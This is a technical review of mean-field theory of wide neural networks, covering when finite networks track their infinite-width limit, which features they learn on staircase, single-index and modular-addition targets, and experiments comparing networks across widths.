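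With a more ordinary initial standard deviation of 1, the same tilt would raise the expected share at +1 to only 50.4 per cent at N = 10,000. A whole layer tips one way only if its neurons start extremely close to the ridge or training first brings them there.

### Targets that take long to learn

Exponential growth matters because some interesting tasks take much longer than a few units of time. These include many single-index targets, which have one hidden direction u. A neuron with a unit weight vector w has to turn towards u, and the overlap a = w·u measures its progress. In d dimensions, a random unit vector typically has an overlap of about 1/√d, so a neuron starts almost perpendicular to u, close to a saddle.

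From there, a positive overlap grows roughly as

da/dt = a^(k−1),

where k is the information exponent, the lowest degree of any non-constant term in the target's Hermite expansion. With d = 100, a typical neuron starts at a = 0.1. The time it takes to reach a = 1 under this simplified equation depends strongly on k:

- For k = 2, the overlap grows as e^t, so the neuron needs ln 10 ≈ 2.3 units of time.
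- For k = 3, the quantity 1/a falls at rate 1. It has to fall from 10 to 1, which takes 9 units.
- For k = 4, the quantity 1/a² falls at rate 2. It has to fall from 100 to 1, which takes about 50 units.

With d = 10,000, the time for k = 4 rises to about 5,000 units. The time grows like ln d for k = 2 and like d^((k−2)/2) for larger k. For k > 2, a bound that grows exponentially with time would therefore require a width that grows exponentially with a power of d.

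### How a deviation grows and shrinks

Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025), in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*, replaced the exponential bound with a more detailed account of the gap Δᵢ between neuron i and its twin on the limiting landscape. As long as the gaps are small, they obey approximately

dΔᵢ/dt = DᵢΔᵢ − (1/N) Σⱼ HᵢⱼΔⱼ + εᵢ.

Dᵢ is the derivative of a neuron's velocity with respect to its own position. It amplifies the gap when the neuron is on a ridge and reduces it when the neuron is in a valley. The matrices Hᵢⱼ describe how displacing one neuron changes the force on another through the shared error. On its own, this interaction can only reduce the sum of the squared gaps. The source εᵢ comes from sampling N neurons and n training examples, and is of order 1/√N + 1/√n for fixed d.

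In the example with neurons θᵢx and exact gradients, the landscape is a straight slope, so Dᵢ is zero. Hᵢⱼ is 2, and the source is −2m₀, where m₀ is the average of the initial parameters. The average gap therefore settles at −m₀, which matches the direct calculation. At the ridge in the previous example, Dᵢ is 1, and the gap grows as e^t.

The usual exponential bound takes the largest growth rate that any neuron could have and applies it to all neurons at all times. This is far too pessimistic for a neuron that is escaping from the saddle of a single-index problem. If its overlap is off by a small amount δ, the equation for a gives

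dδ/dt = (k − 1) a^(k−2) δ = (k − 1) · (da/dt)/a · δ.

The error's growth rate is proportional to the neuron's speed, a property Glasgow and colleagues call self-concordance. A neuron may stay near the saddle for a long time, but for k above 2 it amplifies errors slowly there. With k = 4 and d = 100, the overlap takes 37.5 of the 50 time units to rise from 0.1 to 0.2, and at a = 0.1 an error grows by only 3 per cent per unit.

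Solving the equation shows that δ grows in proportion to a^(k−1). The table compares this growth, as a rises from 0.1 to 1, with the bound from the largest rate, which is k − 1 at a = 1.

| k | Actual growth of a small error | Growth allowed by the largest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10-fold | 10-fold |
| 3 | 100-fold | 7 × 10⁷-fold |
| 4 | 1,000-fold | 3 × 10⁶⁴-fold |

Some neurons start much closer to the saddle than 0.1. For k = 4, a neuron either at most doubles its overlap within time t or started with an overlap of at least about 1/√t, so its error growth is at most of order t^(3/2). This argument fails for k = 2, where a neuron with an initial overlap of e^(−T) moves away from the saddle for the whole time T while its error grows exponentially. Glasgow and colleagues suggest that one might leave out the small fraction of neurons that start this close. But they don't expect any network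 of reasonable width to follow the limit if training draws a constant fraction of neurons exponentially close to a saddle. They speculate that a very small amount of noise might help in that case.

### Errors that pass from neuron to neuron

Even if each neuron amplifies errors only moderately, the whole network could amplify them exponentially. One neuron might escape its saddle, enlarge its error a hundredfold and pass some of it to a second neuron, which escapes later and enlarges it another hundredfold, and so on. Glasgow and colleagues rule this out by assuming that, for neurons still far from the target's directions, the average error that a displaced neuron passes on is at most of order 1/T, where T is the training time. This assumption holds in their single-index problem because neurons escape at very different times and, until they do, point in widely scattered directions, so they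 affect each other only weakly.

They also assume that the target is itself a network with finitely many neurons, that gaps shrink near these target neurons, and that the problem has certain symmetries. Under these assumptions, a number of neurons polynomial in d and T is enough for the network to stay close to the limit until it has learned the target. They verify all the assumptions for a single-index problem with Gaussian inputs, unit weight vectors and no output weights. The target uses the same polynomial activation function as the network, and the information exponent must be at least 4. They say this was the first such result for times longer than ln d.

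The theorem requires N to be at least d^(13k). For d = 32 and k = 4, this is about 10⁷⁸ neurons. The experiments suggest that far fewer are enough. They compared networks of 4,096 to 32,768 neurons with one of 65,536 neurons, which stood in for the limit. Each smaller network started with a subset of the large network's neurons and trained on the same data in the same order, which made it possible to measure the gap between each neuron and its copy in the large network directly.

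They tried six tasks with 32 or 64 inputs, several of which violated the theorem's assumptions. In every task, the squared difference between the functions fell at least as fast as 1/N, and it also shrank almost steadily during training. The average gap between matched neurons also shrank as width increased, but it grew roughly linearly with time. They were looking for a task on which a finite network fails to follow the limit and did not find one. The experiments did not vary d and the training time enough to confirm that the required width is polynomial in both.

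### When the infinite network relies on neurons that no finite network has

The theorem's requirement that weight vectors have unit length matters because, without it, the limit can learn in a way that finite networks cannot. In the infinite network, a tiny fraction of the neurons start with an unusually large overlap of d^(−1/k) or more. If the activation function is homogeneous and the weights can grow without bound, these neurons make fast progress and grow exponentially, so they soon dominate the output, however few they are.

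Glasgow and colleagues estimate that the infinite network then learns the target in a time of order d^((k−2)/k) instead of d^((k−2)/2). For k = 4 and d = 10,000, that is of order 100 instead of 10,000. But only a fraction of roughly e^(−100) of the neurons are responsible for this speedup, so a network of any realistic width almost certainly contains none of them. The same problem can arise when the output weights are trainable and have no upper limit.

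This makes the global convergence theorems for infinite networks a weaker guide to finite ones, because the escape argument works with any positive mass, however small. In such a problem, the limit can describe infinitely wide networks correctly but predict the wrong training time, and possibly the wrong features, for every network small enough to train.

### A bound for all training times

The 2025 theorem covers training only until the network reaches a chosen loss. The 2026 paper by Glasgow and Bruna removes the time limit. Write L(t) for the excess loss of the infinite network, the amount by which its loss exceeds that of the best possible function. The main condition is that

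S = ∫₀^∞ √L(t) dt

is finite. The square root appears because of how amplification depends on the remaining error. The curvature of the landscape Ψ is the average of the error times the second derivative of φ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most C√L(t), where C is a constant that depends on the data and the activation function. As the loss falls, all ridges flatten, and the total amplification over the whole of training is at most e^(CS). No assumption about the shape of the landscape is necessary.

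If L(t) falls as t^(−c), the condition holds for every c above 2. The table shows some examples. Its last column ignores logarithmic factors.

| Excess loss L(t) | ∫√L up to t = 100 | ∫√L up to t = 10,000 | Bound on the squared difference between the functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1 + t)^(−1) | 18 | 198 | none |
| (1 + t)^(−2) | 4.6 | 9.2 | a small power of 1/N that depends on C |
| (1 + t)^(−3) | 1.8 | 1.98 | N^(−1/2) |
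| (1 + t)^(−6) | 0.5 | 0.5 | N^(−1) |

In general, the exponent of 1/N is c/6 for c between 2 and 6 and stays at 1 for larger c. If S is known only to be finite, the bound is of order (d/N)^(1/3). These bounds hold at every time t, with high probability over the random initialization. Similar bounds cover the errors from a finite training set and finite training steps.

The proof divides training into two periods. Up to a time of order N^(1/6), ignoring constants and the dependence on d, it tracks the gaps between neurons and their twins. After that, it uses the fact that both networks are already close to the target function. Gradient descent does not raise the loss, so they stay close to the target and therefore to each other. With a million neurons, the first period lasts about 10 units of time. The loss at the end of it is about 10^(−6), or 1/N, if L(t) falls as t^(−6), but about 0.001,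 or 1/√N, if L(t) falls as t^(−3), so slower learning gives a weaker bound.

The condition also implies that the infinite network's neuron distribution converges, which earlier theorems on global minima had to assume. Each neuron's speed is at most C√L(t), so its path has length at most CS and the neuron comes to rest. The limiting distribution reproduces the target function.

The constants make the bound impractical for calculating a width. For c = 6, it contains a factor e^(20C(B + 1.5)), where B is the time before the loss begins to fall quickly. Even with the smallest values that the theorem allows, C = 1 and B = 1, this factor is about 5 × 10²¹. The width required by the bound is still polynomial in d if B grows like ln d, as it does for single-index targets with k = 2, but if B grows like a power of d, as it does for k = 3 and above, the width is exponential in that power. The 2025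 theorem covers such plateaus for k of at least 4, but only up to a fixed loss.

### Neurons can drift while the function stays close

The bound for all times applies to the function, not to individual neurons. During the first period, the 2026 proof also bounds the root-mean-square gap between the neurons and their twins, which is at most of order t/√N. With a million neurons, this is about 0.01 at t = 10, ignoring constants. After the first period, the proof gives no bound on this gap.

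Glasgow and Bruna explain the difficulty with a simple linear system. Suppose that the neurons can move together in a direction that hardly affects the function: a shift by X changes the output by only √λ·X, where λ is small. Sampling N neurons leaves an error ε of order 1/√N in the function, and this error pushes the neurons along the direction with a force of √λ·ε. The restoring force is even weaker, λX, because it depends on the small change that the shift itself makes to the output. The shift therefore obeys

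dX/dt = −λX + √λ·ε

and settles at ε/√λ. For N = 10,000, take ε = 0.01. If λ = 0.0001, the neurons move by a full unit, although the output changes by only 0.01. The drift takes about 10,000 units of time, so a short experiment would miss most of it.

If the final neurons fill a continuous region instead of sitting at a few points, Glasgow and Bruna expect infinitely many such directions, with λ arbitrarily close to zero. A bound on the Wasserstein distance that holds for all times may then be impossible. The steady growth of the neuron gaps in the 2025 experiments is consistent with this drift, though the linear system does not prove that real networks drift in this way. If they do, two networks trained from different random starts could continue to agree as functions during very long training while their neurons slowly move apart. Glasgow and Bruna leave open whether quantities other than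 the loss, which would include the feature kernel, stay close to the limit for all times.

### How fast the loss falls

To test whether the condition on √L is realistic, Glasgow and Bruna trained ReLU networks with N = 32,768 neurons and used their loss to approximate the infinite network's. The target depended on only one input coordinate, and they varied its smoothness by setting a parameter γ to 1, 2, 4 or 8. They trained both layers on 1,024 examples up to t = 512, with inputs of dimension d = 2 or d = 128. Doubling the width or the number of examples, or halving the step size, gave very similar results.

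For d = 2, the 2026 theory of Chizat, Colombo and colleagues gives a local convergence rate of t^(−(γ+1)) for a variant of this problem. For the roughest target, γ = 1, this is the critical rate t^(−2), at which the integral of √L grows logarithmically. Consistent with this, the integral in the experiment did not level off for γ = 1 but did for the smoother targets. For d = 128, it levelled off for all four targets, at higher values for the rougher ones.

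They also solved the limiting equation on a grid for neurons on an ordinary sphere, with target distributions of varying smoothness. For the smooth targets, the loss fell fast enough to meet the condition. For a target concentrated on a singular set, the network still converged, but too slowly.

These experiments test only the condition on the loss, not how far networks of different widths or random starts move apart. They also use ReLU neurons, which the theorem excludes because the gradients become unstable when a weight vector is close to zero. The theorem assumes fixed output weights. Glasgow and Bruna believe that it extends to trainable output weights, since the condition on the loss would keep those weights bounded, but they have not checked every detail.

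Many practical tasks probably violate the condition. Scaling laws, which describe empirically how a network's loss falls with more training, often show a slower decline than t^(−2). The integral of √L also diverges whenever the infinite network settles at a loss above the best possible one. Nobody has shown that finite networks move away from the limit in all these cases. Glasgow and Bruna write that a proof for slower rates or a counterexample would settle the question.

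## From 2022: which features the theory predicts in solvable problems

Knowing that a finite network is close to its mean-field limit helps researchers predict its features only if they can solve the limiting equation. They can't do this for general data, because the neuron distribution is defined on a space with at least as many dimensions as the input. But if the target depends on only a few inputs or directions, symmetry often lets them describe each neuron with a few numbers, as it did in the Gaussian-class experiments of 2018. Since 2022, researchers have used such reductions to work out which features the neurons learn and in what order.

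### Targets that add one variable at a time

In *The merged-staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) studied targets that depend on only P of d input coordinates, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Any such target is a weighted sum of products of coordinates. The target has the merged-staircase property if the products can be ordered so that each contains at most one coordinate absent from all earlier ones.

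| Target | Merged staircase? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | yes | each product adds one coordinate |
| x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | yes | the long product adds none |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ | no | x₃x₄ adds two at once |
| x₁x₂x₃ | no | it adds three at once |

If one doesn't know in advance which coordinates matter, any linear method with fixed features needs at least order d³ examples to learn either x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ or x₁x₂x₃. Stochastic gradient descent on a wide mean-field network learns x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ from a number of examples proportional to d, but that many are not enough for x₁x₂x₃.

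The explanation comes from a reduced equation for large d. By symmetry, the output of the infinite network does not depend on the irrelevant coordinates, and their weighted sum acts on each neuron like Gaussian noise. Each neuron is then described by only P + 2 numbers: its output weight a, its weights on the P relevant coordinates, and the length of the rest of its weight vector. Each initial weight is of order 1/√d, so the relevant weights start at zero in the limit.

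Take the target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, leave out the noise, and suppose that only the hidden weights move. Up to a constant factor, the weight on coordinate i has the velocity

dwᵢ/dt = a E[(y − f(x)) xᵢ s′(w·x)].

If the output weights average zero, f starts at zero. Write s₁, s₂ and s₃ for the first three derivatives of the activation function s at zero. To leading order in time, the three weights behave as follows:

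- Multiplying the term x₁ of the target by xᵢ = x₁ gives 1, so w₁ has velocity a s₁ from the start and grows like t.
- Multiplying x₁x₂ by x₂ leaves x₁, which correlates with s′(w·x) only once w₁ differs from zero. The velocity of w₂ is a s₂w₁, so w₂ grows like t².
- Multiplying x₁x₂x₃ by x₃ leaves x₁x₂. The velocity of w₃ is a s₃w₁w₂, which is of order t³, so w₃ grows like t⁴.

With all three derivatives equal to one, the weights of a neuron are (at, a²t²/2, a⁴t⁴/8). At t = 0.2, a neuron with a = 1 has weights 0.2, 0.02 and 0.0002, and one with a = −1 has −0.2, 0.02 and 0.0002. All neurons lie on one curve, and each neuron's output weight determines its position. Neurons from two random starts therefore lie at different points on the same curve.

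For the target x₁x₂x₃ alone, the velocity of w₁ is a s₃w₂w₃, and the same rule holds for the other two weights with the indices exchanged. If all three weights are zero, none of them grows. In a network with finite d, they start near 1/√d, and the time they take to move away from zero increases with d. For the target x₁ + x₁x₂x₃, the network learns only x₁. The weight w₁ grows, but w₂ and w₃ stay at zero because each can start to move only if the other is nonzero. The risk is 2 for an output of zero and never falls below 1.

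Abbe and colleagues prove that training with order d examples can reach any desired accuracy exactly when the reduced equation can reach a risk arbitrarily close to zero. This requires the merged-staircase property, and training succeeds for almost every choice of coefficients when the target has that property. The exceptions come from symmetries. For example, the target x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄ stays the same when coordinate 1 is swapped with 2 and 3 with 4, so every neuron keeps w₁ = w₂ and w₃ = w₄. The network must then give x₂x₃ and x₁x₄ the same coefficient as x₁x₃ and x₂x₄, although the target does not contain them. The lowest possible risk is 1, reached when all four coefficients are 1/2. Slightly changing one coefficient of the target usually removes the problem.

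The general proof applies to networks whose hidden weights are trained before their output weights and whose activation function is a polynomial of degree 2^(8P), which is about 17 million for P = 3. For plain staircases like x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, any sufficiently smooth activation function works if its value and first P derivatives at zero are all nonzero. This excludes tanh without a constant term, because its second derivative at zero is zero.

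In one experiment, ordinary joint training of both layers followed the theory closely even in a network of moderate size, with 100 inputs and 100 neurons. The target was the four-step staircase that ends in x₁x₂x₃x₄. Averaged over ten runs, the coefficients of the four products in the network's output rose one after another, from the lowest degree to the highest, and the reduced equation reproduced these curves until convergence. The experiment did not compare individual neurons with the predicted ones.

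### When each component appears

A similar order appears for single-index targets with Gaussian inputs and a hidden direction u. Berthier, Montanari and Zhou (2024), in *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks*, studied when a wide network learns each term in the target's Hermite expansion. Their network has mean-field scaling and unit weight vectors, so in high dimension each neuron reduces to two numbers, its output weight and its overlap with u.

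The output weights learn 1/q times as fast as the hidden weights, where q is small. Berthier and colleagues propose a "canonical learning order". The table gives the learning times for q = 10⁻⁶, with the problem-dependent constants set to one.

| Component of the target | Time at which the network learns it | For q = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| constant | q | 0.000001 |
| linear | ¼ √q ln(1/q) | 0.0035 |
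| quadratic | q^(1/4) | 0.03 |
| cubic | q^(1/6) | 0.10 |
| degree 4 | q^(1/8) | 0.18 |

Between these times the risk stays nearly constant. The drops are short compared with the plateaus. The drop for the cubic component lasts only about q^(1/4), or 0.03. A plot of the loss therefore looks like a staircase, even though the gradient flow is smooth.

None of these times depends on the input dimension d. A kernel method also learns low degrees first, but it needs a time of order dˡ for degree l. In the mean-field network, the small q affects only the order of events and does not make training lazy. The width and the dimension go to infinity first, and the neurons must still turn towards u.

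The canonical order can fail. If the activation function has no Hermite component of some degree, the network never learns the target's component of that degree. If the target's constant and linear components are both zero, the neurons start at a saddle and the schedule no longer applies. Berthier and colleagues expect that any missing component of the target might disturb the order. They prove the order only in special cases, and support it elsewhere with formal asymptotic expansions and numerical solutions.

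### From a training path to a distribution of trained weights

Bayesian theories describe only the trained network, not how training reaches it. Like Neal's work, they start from a prior distribution over the weights. They then give more probability to weights that fit the data, which produces the posterior distribution. Noisy gradient descent with weight decay samples from this posterior after long enough training.

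Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, used this approach to obtain the distribution of a single neuron's input weights. Under mean-field scaling the neurons of a wide layer become independent, and each has a density proportional to exp(−S(w)), where

S(w) = [penalty on large weights] − c · C(w)².

C(w) is the correlation between the network's remaining error and the activation of a neuron with weights w, and c is a constant that grows as the noise falls. The correlation appears squared because the theory averages over the output weight, which can have either sign. The remaining error depends on the whole population of neurons, so the equation is again self-consistent.

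One of the two problems is addition modulo a prime number P. The input encodes two numbers, m and n, by switching on one of P input units for each, and the network must indicate (m + n) mod P. This is like finding the hour that comes n hours after m on a clock with P hours. Each neuron in the network squares the weighted sum of its inputs.

The theory predicts that useful neurons have periodic weights. Suppose that a neuron's weights for the first number follow cos(2πkm/P) and those for the second follow cos(2πkn/P). Squaring their sum produces the product of the two cosines, which equals

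½ cos(2πk(m + n)/P) + ½ cos(2πk(m − n)/P).

The m + n part is a component of the desired answer, and other neurons with the same frequency k but shifted waves can cancel the m − n part. These waves follow from the symmetry of the addition table, which looks the same after any shift of m or n. This symmetry splits S(w) into separate terms for each frequency. Because P is prime, all nonzero frequencies are equivalent, and the phases are uniformly distributed. The theory predicts a population of waves with random frequencies and phases, but it cannot predict which wave a given neuron will carry.

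### Why the features appear suddenly

Let Φ be the squared strength of one frequency in a neuron's weights. In suitable units, the cost of that strength is

P (Φ − gΦ² + Φ³/4),

where g is proportional to the squared remaining error divided by the square of the noise variance σ². The first term is ordinary weight decay, and the second is the benefit from reducing the error. Rubin and colleagues added the third by hand to keep the weights bounded. They chose a form that acts on each frequency separately, and found qualitatively similar results in an approximate treatment of a more natural penalty.

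For small Φ the linear term dominates, so Φ = 0 is always a local minimum. For g near 1 there is another minimum near Φ = 2. The value there is 0.18 P at g = 0.95, zero at g = 1 and −0.22 P at g = 1.05. With P = 401, a value of 0.18 P makes such a neuron about e^72 times less likely, so practically none exist at g = 0.95. They become common only when g reaches about 1, and they appear with Φ already near 2. Physicists call such a jump between separate minima a first-order phase transition, of which boiling is the standard example.

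Only some neurons switch at first, because those that do reduce the error and so lower g. Over a range of noise levels, just enough neurons carry waves to keep g near its critical value, much as water and steam coexist. With 1,000 neurons and P = 401, this mixed phase begins at σ² ≈ 0.227 and ends at about 0.175 as the noise falls, and the remaining error drops by 30 per cent over that range. Below the range, neurons with Φ = 0 at a given frequency become exponentially rare.

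Rubin and colleagues connect this transition to grokking, where a network suddenly improves on new examples long after it has fitted its training examples. Before the transition, the network behaves like a fixed kernel and would need practically the whole addition table to do well. After it, the network has features that suit addition. However, the calculation uses the complete table and varies the noise, so it includes neither unseen examples nor training time. In *Mean field sequence*, Dmitry and Lauren describe the theory as a complete explanation of the modular addition network, verified to extremely high precision. But for that task the paper offers a numerical solution that is consistent with someone else's earlier experiments, and its own trained networks learned a different target.

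That target is a linear function of one direction u plus a cubic correction. In the main experiment, Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks, each with 700 neurons and 150 inputs, on 3,000 examples. When σ² fell below about 0.18, the networks began to learn the cubic part. Most neurons still had overlaps near zero with u, but a separate group appeared near +1 and −1, as the theory predicted. The histogram of overlaps across all networks came closer to the theory as the researchers increased the network size and the amount of data together. A fixed kernel would need about half a million examples to learn the cubic part.

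A further test with only 600 examples reduced the width from 2,800 to 700 and kept the other settings fixed. The narrow networks crossed the transition, and their test loss dropped sharply after a long plateau. At these settings, widening the network leads to the kernel limit, so more neurons meant less feature learning. A comparison across widths therefore tests the mean-field limit only if the other settings change with the width N as mean-field scaling requires.

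### A mechanism that independent neurons lack

In *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning* (2025), Göring, Nam and colleagues tested how much of a trained network such a theory can explain. Their main target function is x₁x₂x₃x₄, the product of four of the 35 inputs, each of which is ±1. They trained networks of 512 ReLU neurons with noisy gradient descent for up to 7.5 million steps, using training sets of 10 to 10,000 examples and seven noise levels.

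In this work, "mean field" refers more narrowly to the approximation that each neuron responds only to the average of the others. The output in the experiments is divided by √N, so the infinite-width limit is a fixed kernel, and the feature learning is an effect of finite width.

The approximation predicts roughly when learning begins. Below a critical number of examples, the network's output has no component along the target, and above it the component rises abruptly. But the trained networks' test error then falls much faster than the theory predicts. Göring and colleagues found that in one trained network, only 9 of the 512 neurons had specialised on the target, with much larger weights on the four relevant inputs than on the other 31.

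They suggest that this happens because the neurons compete. A neuron that happens to start with slightly better alignment receives larger updates and improves further. It also reduces the shared error, which leaves less signal for the other neurons, and weight decay keeps them small. The simple theory draws every neuron from one distribution that depends only on the average, which largely suppresses the effect.

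To imitate it without restoring all the interactions, they gave every input coordinate j its own weight penalty ρⱼ, shared by all neurons, and set

ρⱼ = (α₀ + N/2) / (α₀/d + (N/2)·⟨wⱼ²⟩).

Here ⟨wⱼ²⟩ is the average squared weight on input j, and α₀ is a constant, set to 4 in this test. If the average starts at 1/35, the penalty is 35. If the average then doubles on a relevant input, the penalty there drops to about 18, which lets the weights grow further. Bayesian statisticians have long used this method, which they call automatic relevance determination.

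The extended theory closely matches the trained networks' test error over most of the range of training-set sizes and noise levels. It also reproduces the few strongly specialised neurons. With unlimited data, the noise variance at which the network begins to learn the product of k coordinates is calculated to scale as 1/√(dk) in the simple theory and as 1/√k in the extended one, a difference of about a factor of six for d = 35. This calculation assumes that the relevant inputs already have slightly larger weights.

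The match is strong evidence that selecting inputs matters for this target, but weaker evidence for how training selects them. The trained networks had the same fixed penalty on every input, so the adjustable penalties stand in for interactions between neurons that the theory leaves out. The targets depend on only a few input coordinates, which favours adjustable penalties. Nine neurons are also too few for reliable averages, because if neurons specialised independently, the number that did so would typically vary by about three between random starts.

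### When a change of width preserves learnability

*Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (Vaintrob and Hänni, 2026) shows that, for Bayesian learning under mean-field scaling, every target an infinite network can learn is also learnable by some realistic network.

They measure how hard a target is by the chance that a random network already computes it. For a network of width N with weights drawn from the prior, the probability that the mean squared error is at most ε falls roughly as e^(−Ns). The rate s, the target's reduced entropy, does not depend on the width and measures how far each neuron's weights must depart from typical random ones.

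For networks of fixed depth and a family of targets on d inputs of ±1, they prove that these conditions are equivalent:

- An infinitely wide network learns the targets from a number of examples polynomial in d.
- A network of polynomial width does so.
- Some network of polynomial width and polynomially large weights computes the targets with an error that vanishes as d grows.
- The reduced entropy is polynomial in d.

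Two constructions connect small and infinite networks. Cloning starts from a small network that computes the target and replaces each neuron with many slightly noisy copies. The copies need to match only a few types of neuron, so the penalty per neuron stays moderate at any width. Compression starts from the infinite network and samples polynomially many of its neurons. It preserves their behaviour along the few directions shaped by the data and replaces the rest with fresh random values. Vaintrob and Hänni show that the resulting small network matches the infinite one's output at every input, to within a chosen tolerance.

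The result is about the function a network computes, so two networks can satisfy it with different neurons. It also assumes that training samples from the Bayesian posterior, which gradient descent may not reach in a reasonable time. For example, small networks can compute products of many coordinates, so the theorem implies that these products can be learned from polynomially many examples. But Abbe and colleagues point out that a large class of algorithms that use the data only through noisy averages cannot learn them efficiently when the number of factors grows with d. The proof also requires a bounded activation function, and the degree of the polynomials depends on the depth.

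### Neurons trained alone

If the theory is right, it should be possible to train a neuron using only the combined output of the other neurons. Dmitry and Lauren, of the research organisation Principles of Intelligence, tested this in 2026 on a wide network with one hidden layer, a bounded activation function and two inputs. Each neuron's two input weights give a point in the plane, so one plot can show every neuron. After ordinary joint training, these points formed a cloud shaped like a clover leaf.

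They then trained 2,048 single neurons independently, each from its own random start, to fit the difference between the original target and the finished network's output. Plotted together, the neurons formed the same clover leaf. A new network built from them reached a loss very similar to the finished network's.

The earlier example with neurons θx and target 2x shows why such a small difference can be enough. With weight decay 0.1 and noise, the trained network computes 1.82x, which leaves a remainder of 0.18x. Training a single neuron on this remainder pushes θ up at a constant rate of 0.18 while weight decay pulls it back at 0.1θ, so it settles around θ = 1.82. The noise spreads many such neurons around this value with variance 0.1, exactly as in the jointly trained network. If the finished network computed 1.5x instead, the remainder would be 0.5x and single neurons would settle around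 5, which is inconsistent with the average of 1.5 needed to produce that output.

As a control, Dmitry and Lauren trained single neurons against the output of a different network that behaved more like a fixed kernel. The resulting cloud did not match that network's own neurons, so the agreement in the main experiment is not automatic.

This supports the theory's central claim, that the average output determines the distribution of neurons and that neurons are otherwise nearly independent. It also suggests indirectly that random starts matter little, since 2,048 separate starts reproduced one population. But the evidence is a visual comparison on one small task, with no measured distance between the clouds. The single neurons also responded only to the finished output, not to its history. This is suitable for noisy training that has reached equilibrium. Without noise, neurons can still depend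 on their initial values and on the path that training took, so the test may fail.

Networks with one hidden layer are a favourable case. Each neuron's function depends only on its own few weights, and 2,048 points cover the plane densely when there are two inputs. The neurons interact only through the output, and with a convex loss and noisy training only one distribution is self-consistent. In a deeper network, an experimenter who wanted to train a middle-layer neuron by itself would have to fix the layers below and above it, which both depend on the neuron's own layer.

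## From 2023: networks of different widths compared

Nobody can solve the limiting equations for a deep network trained on a million photographs, because the tables of kernels would be too large to store. Researchers instead train one architecture at several widths and check whether the differences between the networks shrink as the width grows. If the narrower networks steadily approach the widest one, researchers can use the widest one to approximate the limit.

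The outcome depends on how the initial weights and learning rates change with width. *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) points out that µP and the standard scaling both contain free constants, which can be set so that the two agree exactly at any single width. They differ only in how they relate networks of different widths.

### Agreement on images and text

Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, ran this test with µP on four data sets. They trained mostly online, meaning the networks rarely saw the same example twice. N is the number of channels per layer in the ResNets, which classify images. In the transformers, it is the length of the vector that represents each token (a word or part of a word).

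| Data | Network | Training | Width at which the loss curves nearly reach their limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5M, 5 million small images | ResNet-18 | one pass | 128 |
| ImageNet, about a million photographs | ResNet-18 | four passes over randomly altered images | about 512 |
| Wikitext-103, Wikipedia articles | transformer with four layers | one pass | about 4,000 |
| C4, text from the web | GPT-2-style transformer | 2.5 billion tokens | agreement only early in training |

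These widths are realistic. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has a width of 12,288.

Vyas and colleagues also compared individual predictions. They tracked each network's score for the correct answer on held-out images and hidden words, and found that the typical distance from the widest network's scores shrank steadily as width increased. The networks were trained on the data in the same order, so the limit predicts that even their random fluctuations should agree. Early in training on CIFAR-5M, with small batches and a large learning rate, the loss did jump up and down at the same steps at every large width.

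Networks of different widths also learned similar features. In the last block of the CIFAR-5M networks, the histogram of pre-activations over the neurons was Gaussian before training. Afterward it was clearly not Gaussian, but it was nearly the same for all large widths. This is stronger evidence than agreement between lazy networks, whose features agree because they hardly change. The feature kernels, averaged over random starts, also converged, as did the transformers' attention matrices, which record how much each position in a text draws on every other. Vyas and colleagues kept the number of heads fixed and made each head larger. In that limit the attention scores become deterministic, so one can compare the matrices directly.

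Other scalings did not show this agreement. Vyas and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with µP and with the 1/√N scaling of the neural tangent kernel, choosing the constants so that the two coincided at width 128. Under the 1/√N scaling, wider networks learned more slowly, and their tangent kernels aligned less with the target. With the standard scaling on Wikitext-103, a learning rate that suited narrow transformers was too large for the widest ones, which failed to learn. Among the networks that did learn, predictions did not move steadily closer to the widest network's as width increased.

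### Where the agreement weakens

On ImageNet and on text, all the wide networks initially followed the same loss curve, and then the narrower ones fell behind, starting with the narrowest. The width needed to approximate the limit therefore grows with training time.

After long training, the loss as a function of width fitted a power law closely,

loss = D + C N^(−β),

where D is the estimated loss at infinite width. Expansions around the mean-field limit predict β = 1 at a fixed training time. The measured exponents differed between tasks and were far from 1, which suggests that these networks were outside the range where the first correction is enough. Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, found an exponent of 0.52 for Llama-style transformers on Wikitext-103. At that rate, four times the width roughly halves the remaining excess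 loss, whereas β = 1 would quarter it.

Repeating data also weakens the agreement between widths. When Vyas and colleagues trained for many passes on 200,000 of the CIFAR-5M images, the test loss still converged with width, but the training loss did not, even for the widest networks they tried. With 50,000 images, half of them wrongly labelled, the test results also differed substantially between widths.

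### How much two random starts should differ

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, calculated how much deep networks differ when trained from different random starts. At width N, the probability of a history q of kernels and outputs is proportional to exp(N S(q)), where S peaks at the mean-field solution. For large N, almost all the probability lies close to the peak, where S is approximately quadratic. The fluctuations are therefore Gaussian with variance proportional to 1/N, and the curvature of S at the peak determines the constant of proportionality.

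That curvature depends on the sampling error each kernel would have if everything else followed the limit exactly, and on how strongly an error in one quantity disturbs the rest. For example, an error in one layer's feature kernel changes the next layer's kernel.

In the lazy regime with a single training example, the tangent kernel is a constant K, and the remaining error is y e^(−Kt), where y is the target and t is training time. If K deviates from its limit λ by a small amount δ, the error changes by about −y t e^(−λt) δ. The difference in predictions between random starts is therefore zero at first, largest at t = 1/λ, and zero again once the network has fitted the example. For λ = y = 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 in K, the standard deviation of the predictions is about 0.037 at the peak.

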